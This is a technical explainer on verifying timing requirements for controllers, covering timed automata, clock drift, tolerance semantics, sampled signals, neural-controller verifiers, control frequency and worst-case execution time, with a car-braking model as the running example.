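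The number of regions also grows when the constants become more precise. The two clocks of the braking model have 1,944 regions. Changing a constant from 0.30 to 0.301 forces a time unit of one millisecond and raises the number to 725,208, although the behaviour hardly changes. A handbook chapter, *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, describes regions as too fine-grained for practical use. Tools instead work with zones, which combine many regions.

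A zone is a set of clock readings defined by limits on individual clocks and on the differences between them. Differences are useful because they don't change while time passes. In the braking model, x and z are equal while the obstacle is unseen, and both lie between 0 and 0.10. Taking the sample resets x but leaves z alone, so z is then ahead of x by between 0 and 0.10, and it stays ahead by the same amount during the computation. The zone for "Computing and Waiting" is

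0 ≤ x ≤ 0.30 and 0 ≤ z − x ≤ 0.10.

Adding the two upper limits gives z ≤ 0.40, which contradicts the guard z > 0.40, so the search ends without reaching Error. A single zone covers every possible sampling moment and computing time.

In their tutorial *Timed Automata*, Bengtsson and Yi explain how tools store a zone as a table called a difference bound matrix. Each entry is the largest permitted difference between two clocks, and an extra clock that always reads zero allows the table to include limits on single clocks. The tool tightens the entries by adding limits along chains of clocks, as above. One widely used tool is UPPAAL, developed at the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg. The user supplies the automata and asks whether any run reaches the error location.

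### Why limits are easier to check than exact times

Instead of writing an observer by hand, an engineer can use a program to translate a temporal logic formula into an automaton, but this works only for some formulas. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, considers the requirement that every *p* is followed by a *q* exactly 5 time units later. Requirements of this form make satisfiability undecidable in metric temporal logic, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any behaviour satisfies it.

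The difficulty comes from allowing formulas to specify exact delays when time is real-valued. Any number of events can fit into an interval, however short. Formulas that require events to be repeated exactly 5 units later can therefore make a behaviour carry a pattern of any length from one interval to the next, changing it slightly each time. The behaviour can then simulate a computer with unlimited memory, and no algorithm can determine in general whether such a computer will halt.

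Alur, Feder and Henzinger avoid this by banning intervals that consist of a single point. A formula in their logic, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), can require a response between 4.9 and 5.1 time units later, but not at exactly 5. An algorithm can decide whether any MITL formula is satisfiable by translating it into a timed automaton, although this may take exponential memory. If each interval starts at zero or has no upper limit, the problem is in PSPACE, like the search through regions. The braking deadline, with its interval [0, 0.4], is in this easier group. *The Cost of Punctuality* later showed that the ban was stricter than necessary, because some logics that allow exact times are no harder to check than MITL.

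Observers also avoid a problem with describing all acceptable behaviours in one automaton and checking whether the controller's behaviours are among them. Alur and Dill prove that no algorithm can do this check in general if the automaton for the requirement is nondeterministic, meaning that the same events can lead it to different locations. An observer like the one above only requires checking whether a bad location can be reached, which an algorithm can always do.

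### When a tiny clock error makes a large difference

The braking model passes with no margin, so an extra millisecond makes it fail. An engineer might reserve a margin. If the longest computation takes 0.28 s, 0.02 s is left over, and a clock that runs 1% slow uses only 4 ms of it over 0.4 s. The timing error has a small effect here, but in some automata even small timing errors can have large effects.

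*Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (Kordy, Langerak and Polderman, 2010) reproduces an example based on a result of Anuj Puri. The example is an automaton with two clocks, x and y, and four locations: a starting location, an error location, and q₁ and q₂, between which it can cycle. It first enters q₁ with x = 1 and y = 0. It can move from q₁ to q₂ while x ≤ 2, resetting x, and return to q₁ once y ≥ 2, resetting y.

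With perfect clocks, x is always at least 1 when the automaton enters q₁. The automaton therefore leaves q₁ within 1 time unit, when y is at most 1. At least one more unit then passes before y reaches 2. Because x restarts from zero when the automaton leaves q₁, x is at least 1 when the automaton returns.

Now let the clocks drift at a small rate ε, so that each advances by between (1 − ε)t and (1 + ε)t during a time t. Suppose the automaton enters q₁ with x = β and y = 0, and waits until x = 2. A perfect y would show 2 − β, but a fast one can show 2 − β + ε. Clock y then reaches 2 too early, and the automaton returns to q₁ with x = β − ε. Each further round lowers this value by another ε. After about 1/ε rounds, the automaton enters q₁ with both clocks at zero. No run with perfect clocks reaches this state, and from it the automaton can reach the error location.

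The automaton passes standard verification but is unsafe for any positive clock drift, so better clocks only delay the error. If the time unit is one second and the drift is one part in a million, this run takes a million rounds of two seconds each, or about 23 days, to reach the error.

Calculating the reachable states as a function of ε is not possible in general, since the problem is undecidable for automata with three clocks. Puri therefore defined a different set, the states that are reachable for every positive ε, however small:

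R = ⋂ Reach_ε, taken over all ε > 0.

He proved that an algorithm can compute this set by adding whole regions when they lie on a cycle, because drift can carry the automaton from any point of such a region to any other. Kordy and colleagues implemented a zone-based version in a prototype of UPPAAL.

They tested it on a protocol that keeps sound and video together. Sound packets play every 30 ms and video frames ideally every 40 ms. Video may run at most 15 ms ahead of the sound or 150 ms behind it. When both streams start together and arrive perfectly on schedule, ordinary verification finds no errors, but the robust analysis finds that the video can lose synchronisation. The protocol tracks the gap with a counter that goes down by one every millisecond and up by 40 with each frame, and separate clocks time these two changes. If the millisecond clock runs slightly fast, the counter slowly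 falls. The protocol corrects video that is too early but not video that is too late. With clocks that differ by 20 parts per million, the video would reach the 150 ms limit after about two hours of playback. The robust analysis took 275 s, compared with 0.2 s for ordinary verification.

The protocol's other errors gave the same result in both analyses, because an event restarts the clocks involved before drift can build up. The same is true of the braking observer, where each new obstacle resets z. Drift is dangerous when components run side by side on separate clocks. Suppose a camera and a control computer both run at 10 Hz, and each image arrives 5 ms before the tick at which the computer reads it. If the camera's clock is slower by 20 parts per million, the 5 ms margin is gone after 250 s. Each image then just misses its tick and waits almost 0.1 s for the next one. A verification that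 assumed perfect clocks and a constant 5 ms wait would omit nearly all of this delay.

### What "almost as soon as possible" allows

A real computer's clock drifts, and the computer also takes time to react. In the usual interpretation of a timed automaton, the controller detects an event the moment it happens and can respond in the same instant. Alur and Dill describe an automaton that even depends on ever faster reactions, because the delay between two events has to shrink every time, for example from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. If all events must fall on multiples of some fixed step, however small, this automaton has no accepting run.

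De Wulf and colleagues propose keeping the simple model and changing how the verification interprets it. Their "almost ASAP" semantics, short for "almost as soon as possible", has one tolerance parameter, Δ. It relaxes the controller's behaviour as follows:

- An edge becomes compulsory only when the controller has been in its location for more than Δ and the guard has held for more than Δ.
- Up to Δ may pass between an event in the environment and the moment it becomes compulsory for a waiting controller to handle it.
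- A guard that requires a clock to be between a and b also accepts readings from a − Δ to b + Δ.

Controllers in this framework have no invariants because the first rule already forces them to act. Verification has to show that no bad location is reachable, whatever the controller does within these limits.

A minimal controller for the car receives *appear* and then sends *brake*. It may receive the event up to Δ late and send the command up to Δ after that, so braking starts within 2Δ. The deadline of 0.4 s therefore allows a Δ of up to 0.2 s.

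A controller that is safe for one value of Δ is also safe for every smaller one. De Wulf and colleagues summarise this as "faster is better" and note that it doesn't hold for scheduling in general, as the earlier example of a job that finished early and delayed the whole system shows. The rule holds here because Δ is only an upper limit. A controller with a larger Δ may do everything it could do with a smaller one, so reducing Δ can't introduce new behaviour. An engineer can therefore find the largest safe Δ to any precision by repeatedly halving the search range and testing each value with an ordinary tool such as UPPAAL.

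Some controllers are safe only if Δ is exactly zero. In an example from De Wulf and colleagues, a controller sends a request every time unit, receives an answer and must acknowledge it before a time limit expires. The next answer comes at least one unit after the last acknowledgement. If the limit is 1 unit, each late acknowledgement delays the next one, so any constant delay eventually causes a failure. Ordinary verification accepts this controller, but no computer can run it safely. If the limit is 2 units, the controller is safe for every Δ below 1/3.

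### From the tolerance to the hardware

A positive Δ is useful because it leads to a condition on real hardware. De Wulf and colleagues define a simple program that runs any such controller. In each loop, it reads the clock, checks the sensors for new events, evaluates the guards and takes one edge if any is open. Two numbers describe the hardware: Δ_L is the longest time one loop can take, and Δ_P is the interval between ticks of the digital clock. The theorem states that if

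3Δ_L + 4Δ_P < Δ,

everything the program can do is also possible for the model with tolerance Δ. If the model is safe, so is the program.

The coefficients in 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P come from adding up four possible timing errors. The program has to widen its guards by Δ_L + Δ_P, rounded up to a whole tick, so that it doesn't miss a moment between two loops. This adds less than Δ_L + 2Δ_P. Rounding the current time down to a tick can add as much as Δ_P. The program's record of when it reset a clock can differ from the model's by Δ_L + Δ_P. The program may also take an edge up to Δ_L after reading the time.

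For the minimal braking controller, Δ can be 0.2 s. With a clock that ticks every millisecond, the theorem requires the loop to finish in less than 65 ms. This is sufficient but stricter than this controller needs, because the theorem's rule applies to every controller of this type. An event that arrives just after a sensor check waits for the next loop, where the program handles it, and the brake command follows in the loop after that. The car therefore brakes within three loops, so loops of up to 133 ms would meet the deadline.

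Another version of the theorem allows for clock drift. If the hardware clock can gain or lose a fraction ε, and M is the largest constant in the controller, the condition becomes

(2εM + (3 + ε)Δ_L + (4 + 2ε)Δ_P) / (1 − ε) < Δ.

De Wulf and colleagues apply it to a Lego Mindstorms brick, a small programmable toy computer with a loop time of 6 ms, a clock tick of 1 ms and a drift of at most 1%. For the controller with the 2-unit limit, M is 2. If the time unit is a second, the left-hand side comes to about 63 ms, well below the permitted 333 ms. Drift accounts for about 40 of the 63 ms, because its effect grows with the time the controller has to measure.

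In *Systematic Implementation of Real-Time Models*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin also apply the approach successfully to a real protocol, the Philips audio control protocol, which encodes binary messages in the timing of a signal. The size of their first translation into ordinary timed automata grew exponentially with the number of input events, so they replaced it with one that grows at most with the square of the controller's size. They then verified the protocol and automatically generated the code for two Lego bricks. According to *Almost ASAP semantics*, the research group's project page at ULB, the protocol meets its requirements with a tolerance of 1/5 of a time unit but not with 1/4.

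### Finding the slack and designing for it

The tolerance Δ treats all the timing constraints in a controller alike, although some matter much more than others. Bendík and colleagues look for a smallest set of constraints that keeps the unsafe locations unreachable, then calculate how far each one could be relaxed. In the braking model, the minimum computing time of 0.08 s can be removed without affecting safety. The limits of 0.10 and 0.30 s and the observer's 0.40 s are all necessary, and none of them can be relaxed. An ordinary "safe" verdict doesn't include this information. When constraints have no slack, Bendík and colleagues recommend tightening some of them, because otherwise a small disturbance leads to a violation.

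Engineers can also build in a margin from the start. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) translates an STL formula into a timed automaton and tightens its guards by a margin θ, so a guard that accepted times from t₁ to t₂ accepts only those from t₁ + θ to t₂ − θ. Any plan that satisfies the stricter automaton has a time robustness of at least θ. With a margin of 0.05 s, a braking deadline of 0.4 s would become 0.35 s.

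*Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024), by Barbot, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, treats timing errors as an opponent's moves in a game. The controller chooses how long to wait and which edge to take. The opponent may then lengthen or shorten the wait by up to δ, so the controller can only choose edges that it could take at any time in that range. With a δ of 0.02 s, it would have to schedule braking no later than 0.38 s after the obstacle appears. The paper's algorithm determines whether the controller can keep reaching its goal for ever for some positive δ.

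Barbot and colleagues don't let the opponent disturb edges that require a clock to have one exact value. A model can then combine a reliable component, such as a hardware timer that triggers a camera, with less predictable software. The problem remains in PSPACE with this exception.

*Timed Parity Games* (2010) shows how to construct a controller that achieves its goal despite a disturbance of known size, even when the environment is also an opponent. For this more general game, the paper left open how to decide whether the controller can tolerate any disturbance greater than zero. In *A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications*, Traonouez (2012) looks for the largest disturbance that a specification can tolerate. When the controller loses the game, his method extracts the opponent's winning strategy, finds the disturbances for which it succeeds, excludes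 those values and tries again. Timed shields, which block or replace a learned policy's unsafe actions, are based on similar games.

### What the theorem requires of a learned policy

These results don't depend on how a controller computes its output. A neural network with billions of parameters can appear in a timed automaton as a single location with a minimum and a maximum duration. Without the invariant x ≤ 0.30, which sets the maximum for the Computing location, the automaton can stay there indefinitely and Error is reachable, however fast the network usually is.

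Running the network inside the control loop would be a poor design, because with a Δ_L of 0.3 s and a 1 ms clock, the theorem requires a Δ of more than 0.904 s, while the braking deadline allows only 0.2 s. De Wulf and colleagues recommend modelling long computations explicitly, for example with their worst-case execution time, an upper bound on a program's running time over all inputs and hardware states. The network then runs alongside a short loop that only starts it, collects its result and sends the command.

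Suppose the engineers limit the network to 0.25 s. The wait for a sample and the computation then take at most 0.35 s together. The short loop can add up to Δ when it takes the sample, again when it notices the result, and again when it sends the brake command. The deadline requires 0.35 + 3Δ ≤ 0.40, so Δ can be at most 16.7 ms. With a 1 ms clock and no drift, the loop has to finish in about 4.2 ms. An ordinary embedded processor can do this, but the Lego brick, with its 6 ms loop, would be slightly too slow.

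The theorem applies only if the program meets the 0.25 s limit for every image and every state of the computer. Measurements can show that the program exceeds this limit, but they can't prove that it never will.

A time limit on the network also doesn't constrain its output. The braking model assumes that the first image of an obstacle always leads to a brake command. If the network can miss the obstacle in one image and detect it in the next, 0.1 s later, the original controller may take 0.5 s to respond. An engineer can model this by adding an edge from Computing back to Unseen, which makes Error reachable even though every computation finishes on time.

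## What changes when the control frequency differs from the one the specification assumed?

Control software often counts time in steps because simulators and training programs advance one step at a time. A deadline written in steps therefore gets longer when the control frequency drops. In the running example, the braking deadline of 0.4 s is 4 steps at 10 Hz. If an engineer halves the frequency to make room for a larger network but leaves "4 steps" in the formula, the deadline becomes 0.8 s. A car that waits that long before braking needs 30.75 m to stop, but it still passes the check.

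*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve benchmarks for programs that verify neural controllers and gives the time limits for several of them in both seconds and steps. Twenty steps last 0.4 s in one version of a double-pendulum benchmark, 1 s in the other, and 2 s in an aeroplane benchmark.

A requirement written in seconds means the same thing at any control frequency. But a program that checks a recorded drive receives only samples, so it may miss a violation that occurs between them.

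### What samples miss

Suppose the distance to an obstacle changes by at most 15 m/s and a recorder samples it every 0.1 s. Two successive samples both show 2.5 m. In between, the distance could fall for 0.05 s and rise for 0.05 s, which would take it down by 0.75 m to 1.75 m. The requirement "always at least 2 m" would then hold at both samples, with a margin of 0.5 m, and fail between them. In general, if two neighbouring samples are a and b, the signal changes at a rate of at most L, and the sampling period is Δ, the signal can fall as low as

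(a + b)/2 − LΔ/2.

Sampling can miss short events. At 10 Hz, a driver's 0.05 s tap on the brakes can fall between two samples, so the recording shows no braking.

A formula can also pass because no sample falls in the interval it constrains. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) give the example of a 2.4 s signal sampled every 0.5 s. The last sample comes at 2.0 s, so a requirement that something always hold between 2.2 and 4.2 s passes.

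### Proving a continuous requirement from samples

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, show how samples can still prove a formula about the continuous signal. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a bound E(Δ) on how much the signal can change in one sampling period. If its greatest rate of change is L, then E(Δ) = LΔ.
2. Shorten every "eventually" interval by Δ at both ends, and lengthen every "always" interval by Δ at both ends.
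3. Make sure that every interval contains a sample. A period of less than a third of the shortest interval in the original formula is enough, provided the recording is long enough to cover them all.
4. Compute the space robustness of the adjusted formula on the samples.

If the robustness is greater than E(Δ), the continuous signal satisfies the original formula. One test signal is sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Its slope never exceeds 3, so it can change by at most 0.6 between samples. The formula requires that whenever the signal is at 1.5 or more, it falls to −1 or less between π and 2π time units later. The robustness on the samples is 0.7428, which is greater than 0.6, so the continuous signal satisfies the formula. A value below 0.6 would have left the question open until someone sampled faster.

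The car that stops 2.5 m short of the obstacle meets the requirement to stay at least 2 m away with a margin of 0.5 m. At 10 Hz the bound is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 m, which is larger than the margin, so the test is inconclusive. A conclusive result would need a sampling period below 0.033 s. The bound is twice the 0.75 m dip because the theorem guarantees each part of a formula for a full period on either side of a sample, which is necessary for formulas with nested operators.

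The bound is also crude, because the car travels at 15 m/s only while it is far from the obstacle. Once it has slowed to a speed v, it still needs v²/12 metres to stop, so its margin is 0.5 + v²/12 metres. The distance changes by at most 0.1v metres before the next sample, which is less than the margin at every speed, so 10 Hz is sufficient for this simple requirement after all. Fainekos and Pappas propose local bounds of this kind as an improvement to their method. Safety filters, which correct unsafe commands at run time, must also allow for motion before the next correction.

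The response requirement is harder. Step 2 changes its interval from [0, 0.4] to [0.1, 0.3]. Cutting 0.1 s from the end allows for an obstacle that appeared just after the previous sample. Step 3 requires a period below 0.133 s, which 10 Hz satisfies. But step 4 fails. Full braking exceeds the 5 m/s² threshold by only 1 m/s², while the bound on the change in deceleration is 6 m/s² however short the period is, because the idealised car's deceleration jumps from 0 to 6 m/s².

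### Which formulas survive sampling

In *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, Furia and Rossi (2018) avoid this difficulty by using true-or-false values and requiring all of them to stay constant for at least one sampling period after any change. Without this condition, a value could be false at every sample and true in between.

Under the condition, samples of a correct drive satisfy the formula after its time limits are converted to steps. Limits that aren't a whole number of steps have to be rounded down for "always" and up for "eventually", so that the test doesn't reject a correct car. This rounding is dangerous when the test is used to approve a car. With a period of 0.15 s, a limit of 0.4 s is 2.67 steps, which rounds up to 3. But 3 steps last 0.45 s, and a car that starts braking at 0.45 s needs 25.5 m.

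Approving a car requires a stricter test. If braking shows at a sample between l and u steps after the trigger, then in continuous time it may have come between l − 1 and u + 1 steps after it. An "always" requirement that holds at samples l to u is certain only from l + 1 to u − 1. Applied to the 0.4 s deadline, the rule gives these tests:

| Sampling frequency | Duration of "4 steps" | Braking must show at one of these samples after the trigger | Latest of these samples |
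|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 0.2 s | 1 to 7 | 0.35 s |
| 10 Hz | 0.4 s | 1 to 3 | 0.3 s |
| 5 Hz | 0.8 s | 1 | 0.2 s |

For this to work, the trigger *appear* must stay true for at least one period after the obstacle comes into view, because sampling would almost always miss a trigger that was true only for an instant. The condition also applies to all the values jointly, so at 10 Hz the car must not start braking 0.05 s after *appear* becomes false. Nothing physically enforces this, so an engineer has to show separately that it holds or choose a shorter period.

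Furia and Rossi's main results hold for flat formulas, in which no temporal operator contains another. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because they require a formula to hold at every moment, so it doesn't need an outer "always". For example, *appear* → ◇[0,0.4] *brake* is flat. The stricter version, which requires the car to keep braking for 2.4 s, is not flat because it has an "always" inside an "eventually".

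The usual way to remove nesting is to name the inner formula and treat it as one more true-or-false value. This can break the condition on changes. If the car brakes for 2.5 s, the statement "the car will brake for the next 2.4 s" is true for only 0.1 s, which is just long enough for sampling at 10 Hz but too short at 5 Hz.

### How verifiers of neural controllers treat time

To cover every drive, not just a recorded one, a verifier needs a model of the network, the machine and the timing between them. The usual timing model is sample-and-hold control. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, 2019) defines it with a fixed period τ. The controller reads the state at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on. The command for each reading takes effect at the moment of the reading and stays constant until the next one.

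Three of the four tools in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe use this model. They start from a set of possible initial states and calculate bounds on the commands the network could give for any of them. They then calculate a set that contains every state the machine could pass through while the command is in force, and repeat this for the next period. The result therefore includes any dip that could occur between readings.

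The competition also defines discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, and these do lose information. They use Euler's method, which treats the machine's speed as constant during each step. For the car in the running example, a step of 0.1 s gives a braking distance of 19.5 m instead of 18.75 m. This overestimate is safe, but the method underestimates the distance travelled when the car accelerates towards an obstacle, which is unsafe.

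The control periods in the benchmarks range from 0.02 s for balancing a pole on a cart to 1 s for docking a spacecraft. Adaptive cruise control, which must keep a safe distance when the car ahead slows down, uses 0.1 s. The sample-and-hold model assumes that the network needs no time to compute a command, so each command takes effect at the instant of the reading. The pole-balancing benchmark lists a controller "latency" of 0.02 s but does not specify whether this is a computing delay or the control period.

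The fourth tool, immrax, can't model a held command, so it assumes that the network recalculates its output continuously. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum's angle has to be between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s after the start. The other three tools prove this for a controller that updates every 0.05 s. With continuous feedback, the same network fails, and in one simulation the pendulum hasn't reached the permitted range by 0.5 s. A proof for one frequency therefore doesn't carry over to a higher one. Holding a command may help here because the network computed it when the angle was larger, and the network pushes harder at larger angles.

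Higher frequencies also make proofs harder. Over the 10 s pole-balancing benchmark, the verifier has to bound the network's output 500 times, and each bound adds some imprecision. CORA, the only tool that succeeded, had to shrink the set of initial states to 40% of its original radius in each dimension. The networks in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than a driving model has.

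For a fixed sampling period, Liu proves that an algorithm can always either construct a sample-and-hold controller that meets the requirement or show that none could meet a slightly stricter requirement under slightly larger disturbances. The stricter requirement counts a state as safe only if all states within a small distance are also safe, which resembles the margin of Fainekos and Pappas. Liu left open whether an algorithm can decide if a suitable controller exists when the period may take any value.

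### Adding the delay to the model

A verifier that assumes instant output can still check a delayed controller if the model stores the command that is on its way. Let xᵢ be the machine's state at tick i, π the policy, and F(x, u) the state that results from applying command u for one period. Without delay, the loop is

xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)).

With a delay of one period, the machine still follows the command that the policy computed from the previous state. If qᵢ is that command, then

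xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, qᵢ) and qᵢ₊₁ = π(xᵢ).

The pair (xᵢ, qᵢ) is the new state, and a verifier can treat it like the state of any other machine. The engineer has to specify the first stored command, such as "keep the present speed". A delay of n periods requires n stored commands.

If the car in the running example has a period of 0.1 s and an end-to-end latency of 0.3 s, the model stores three commands. In the worst case, the car waits 0.1 s for the first image, so it starts braking after 0.4 s and stops with 0.25 m to spare. In the model without stored commands, it starts braking after 0.1 s and has 4.75 m to spare. Both models pass. If the latency rises to 0.4 s, the real car needs 26.25 m to stop and hits the obstacle, but the model without stored commands still gives a margin of 4.75 m.

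This construction assumes that every output takes the same whole number of periods to arrive. If the latency varies, the model must include every possible arrival time, which enlarges the set of reachable states and makes the proof harder.

### How training ties a policy to its step length

The network can make worse decisions at the new frequency even when the timing in the model is correct. Researchers have studied this problem in Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward for taking action a in state s for one step and acting as well as possible afterwards.

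If the car brakes for one step of 0.1 s instead of coasting, it is 0.6 m/s slower afterwards. With a step of 1 ms, the difference is only 0.006 m/s, and the next action can correct it. As the steps get shorter, the values of all the actions therefore approach one another, until errors in the network's estimates hide the difference between braking and coasting. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier proved in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (2019) that this difference disappears as the step length approaches zero. They proposed dividing the difference by the step length and learning the result instead.

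*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that can repeat each action for several steps. Repeating an action makes its effect easier to learn but leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake.

The choice of frequency still matters with newer methods. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares controllers trained to act every 32 ms with others trained to act every 128 ms. The method it proposes kept most of its performance at the lower frequency, while the other methods lost considerably more. Each controller ran at the frequency it was trained at, so the loss came from the low frequency itself, not from a mismatch.

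### Running a trained policy at another frequency

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) took vision-language-action models trained to control a simulated robot arm at 20 Hz and ran them at 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 Hz. The time allowed for each task stayed the same, so 220 steps at 20 Hz became 55 steps at 5 Hz. Across eight models, the average success rate was 93.2% under normal conditions and 15.3% at 5 Hz. The researchers had predicted that changing the frequency would do little harm.

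The main cause is that the arm completes more of each requested movement when the control frequency is lower. Most of these models request a small movement of the hand, which a low-level controller starts to carry out. At 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17% of that movement in the 50 ms before the next action arrives, so the models learned to request nearly the maximum of 5 cm. At 5 Hz, the arm has 200 ms and completes about 64%, so it overshoots. When Cui and colleagues replayed the same eight actions at both frequencies, the hand moved 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz. This single replay illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the overshoot usually is.

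The models also get new camera images less often. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the eight, produces eight actions from each set of images and executes them all before it gets new images. Those eight actions last 0.4 s at 20 Hz and 1.6 s at 5 Hz. Cui and colleagues tested separately whether the model needed more time or more frequent images. At 5 Hz it achieved 9.9% of its normal success rate. This rose to 20.6% with four times as much time, and to 80.3% when the model executed only two actions per set of images, which restored the original 0.4 s interval.

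Nothing in these tasks moves by itself, so missed moving targets don't explain the low success rate. A car controlled at 5 Hz would have the same problems with its actions and would also have less road left.

Higher frequencies also caused trouble for some models. The model π₀.₅ succeeded in 92.9% of attempts at 100 Hz because it takes a new observation after every few actions. When it had to execute every planned action before observing again, its success rate dropped to 49%. Cosmos Policy, which predicts video along with its actions, did badly even at 50 Hz. Cui and colleagues suggest that training on video with a fixed frame rate ties the actions to that rate, though only two of their models predict video.

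Training a model to cope with altered camera views didn't help it cope with altered control frequencies. OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with such training, averaged 65.3% over the five altered frequencies, compared with 66.1% for the original. A policy can therefore pass many robustness tests and still depend on running at a particular control frequency.

One remedy is to have the model learn how actions change over time. *ODE Policy* learns this rate of change and integrates it in steps of any chosen length to produce the movement. A model trained at 20 Hz succeeded in 94.8% of attempts at that frequency, 93.3% at 40 Hz and 92.5% at 80 Hz, and took the same time to complete the tasks. At the higher frequencies the arm receives more points along the same path, so it doesn't speed up or overshoot. However, raising the frequency this way doesn't shorten the wait between the appearance of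 a new obstacle and the next inference.

A lower frequency can even help. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that policies transferred from simulation to a real robot oscillated less when they acted less often. The joints had time to settle before the next action, so the policy reacted less to brief disturbances that were absent from simulation.

*TARC* (2025) lets the policy choose its own control frequency. On a four-legged Go1 robot, this policy got a higher reward than one with a fixed high frequency while acting less than half as often. It acted less often on gentle curves and more often when the robot had to change speed. On a small radio-controlled car, reward did not differ measurably across five runs per policy, but the throttle moved 21% less with the adaptive policy.

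For a deadline, however, the longest control period matters, not the average. A policy of this kind would tend to act least often on a straight, empty road, where an obstacle is least expected. If it also took images only when about to act, and held a command for 0.4 s, an obstacle that appeared just after an image would go undetected for the car's entire 0.4 s. With an end-to-end latency of 0.3 s, the policy could hold a command for at most 0.1 s to meet the deadline.

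## Can the running time of a learned policy be bounded?

The calculations so far assume that the policy's computing time is known. The timed automaton for the car assumes that no computation takes longer than 0.30 s, and a verifier that stores delayed commands must be given the number of periods by which they are late. Both figures depend on the computer that runs the network and on everything else running on it.

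### From one program to a schedule

A program's worst-case execution time is the upper bound on its running time when nothing interrupts the program. Engineers derive this bound by finding the longest path through the program and adding up the most time each instruction could take on a particular processor, including waits for memory. This is manageable for a short control loop on a simple chip.

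A program with a short execution time can still finish late if it shares the processor. A set of tasks is schedulable if every task always meets its deadline under the rule that decides which task runs. Suppose one processor in the car runs three periodic tasks, and each must finish before its next run is due. Tasks with shorter periods have priority and can interrupt those with longer periods.

| Task | Period (ms) | Worst-case execution time (ms) | Latest finish after its start is due (ms) |
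|---|---|---|---|
| Brake loop | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Image decoding | 40 | 10 | 14 |
| Policy network | 100 | 45 | 95 |

The last column comes from a standard test. A task finishes latest when all the tasks with higher priority become due at the same moment as it does. If it then needs R milliseconds to finish, a higher-priority task with period T runs R/T times in the meantime, rounded up. With C for the task's own execution time, and Cⱼ and Tⱼ for those of each higher-priority task,

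R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ.

R is on both sides of the equation, so the engineer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the result stops changing. For the network, a first guess of 57 ms (one run of each task) leads to 77, 81, 93 and finally 95 ms. In that time the brake loop runs ten times and image decoding runs three times, which together take 50 ms, and the network uses the other 45 ms.

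All three tasks meet their deadlines. If the network needed 51 ms instead of 45, it would finish after 103 ms and miss its deadline, even though the processor would still be idle 4% of the time. The test also assumes that the brake loop can interrupt the network. If the network ran for 45 ms without interruption, the brake loop would miss several deadlines in a row.

*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to several accelerators, the specialised chips that run neural networks. It divides each network into smaller jobs, with a worst-case execution time for each job on each processor. Less urgent requests may change the schedule during operation only if the tasks with hard deadlines remain schedulable. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the execution times, because a schedulability test cannot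 detect that the 45 ms in the table should have been 51 ms.

### Why the slowest run so far is not a bound

Most published latencies for large networks are measurements. One run in twenty takes longer than the 95th-percentile latency, so a policy that runs ten times a second exceeds it once every two seconds on average.

The longest time measured in a test is better evidence, but it is still not a bound. Suppose engineers time 1,000 inferences and none takes longer than 0.3 s. Even if the runs are independent and conditions on the road match those in the test, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of inferences will exceed 0.3 s. At ten inferences a second, that could still mean an overrun every 33 s on average. To show with the same confidence that overruns happen less than once an hour, they would need about 108,000 runs without an overrun.

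The test conditions often differ from those on the road as well. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports the median of 50 runs after ten warm-up runs. Its timing starts with the images already in the GPU's memory, so it excludes input preparation and communication. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, timed SmolVLA, a small VLA model, 100 times on one observation. The mean was 405.2 ms and the 95th percentile 407.5 ms. Because the test repeated a single observation, the small gap between these figures doesn't show how much the time varies between observations. Agouzoul notes that delays in real use also depend on GPU scheduling, the network connection and the complexity of the input.

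*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deliberate attempts to slow down neural networks, uses "worst case" only for a proven or exhaustively established maximum. It describes the slowest inputs found so far as high-cost or near-worst.

### What makes inference time vary

Some networks perform the same operations on every input, but many systems built around them do more work on some inputs than on others. An object detector, for example, usually proposes many overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. Common implementations compare boxes in pairs, so the time can grow with the square of the number of boxes. A tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, compares each new detection with every object it is already following, so both steps take longer at a crowded junction than on an empty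 road.

Other networks are designed to save time by doing less computation on some inputs. An early-exit network stops at an intermediate layer if its confidence score is high enough, and some image models skip parts of the image. These designs reduce the average running time, but a difficult input can still require the full computation.

For models that produce their output token by token, in small units of text or action, running time also depends on the number of tokens. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan et al., 2026) timed 18 open VLA models on two computers suitable for robots. On one of them, Nvidia's Jetson Thor, each token took 20 to 52 ms. VLA-0 produces 208 tokens for each set of actions and takes 6.3 s. GR00T N1.7 has nearly as many parameters but is 53 times faster, because it refines a whole set of actions at once in a few steps. Across all the models, the number of parameters explained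 at most 15% of the variation in latency.

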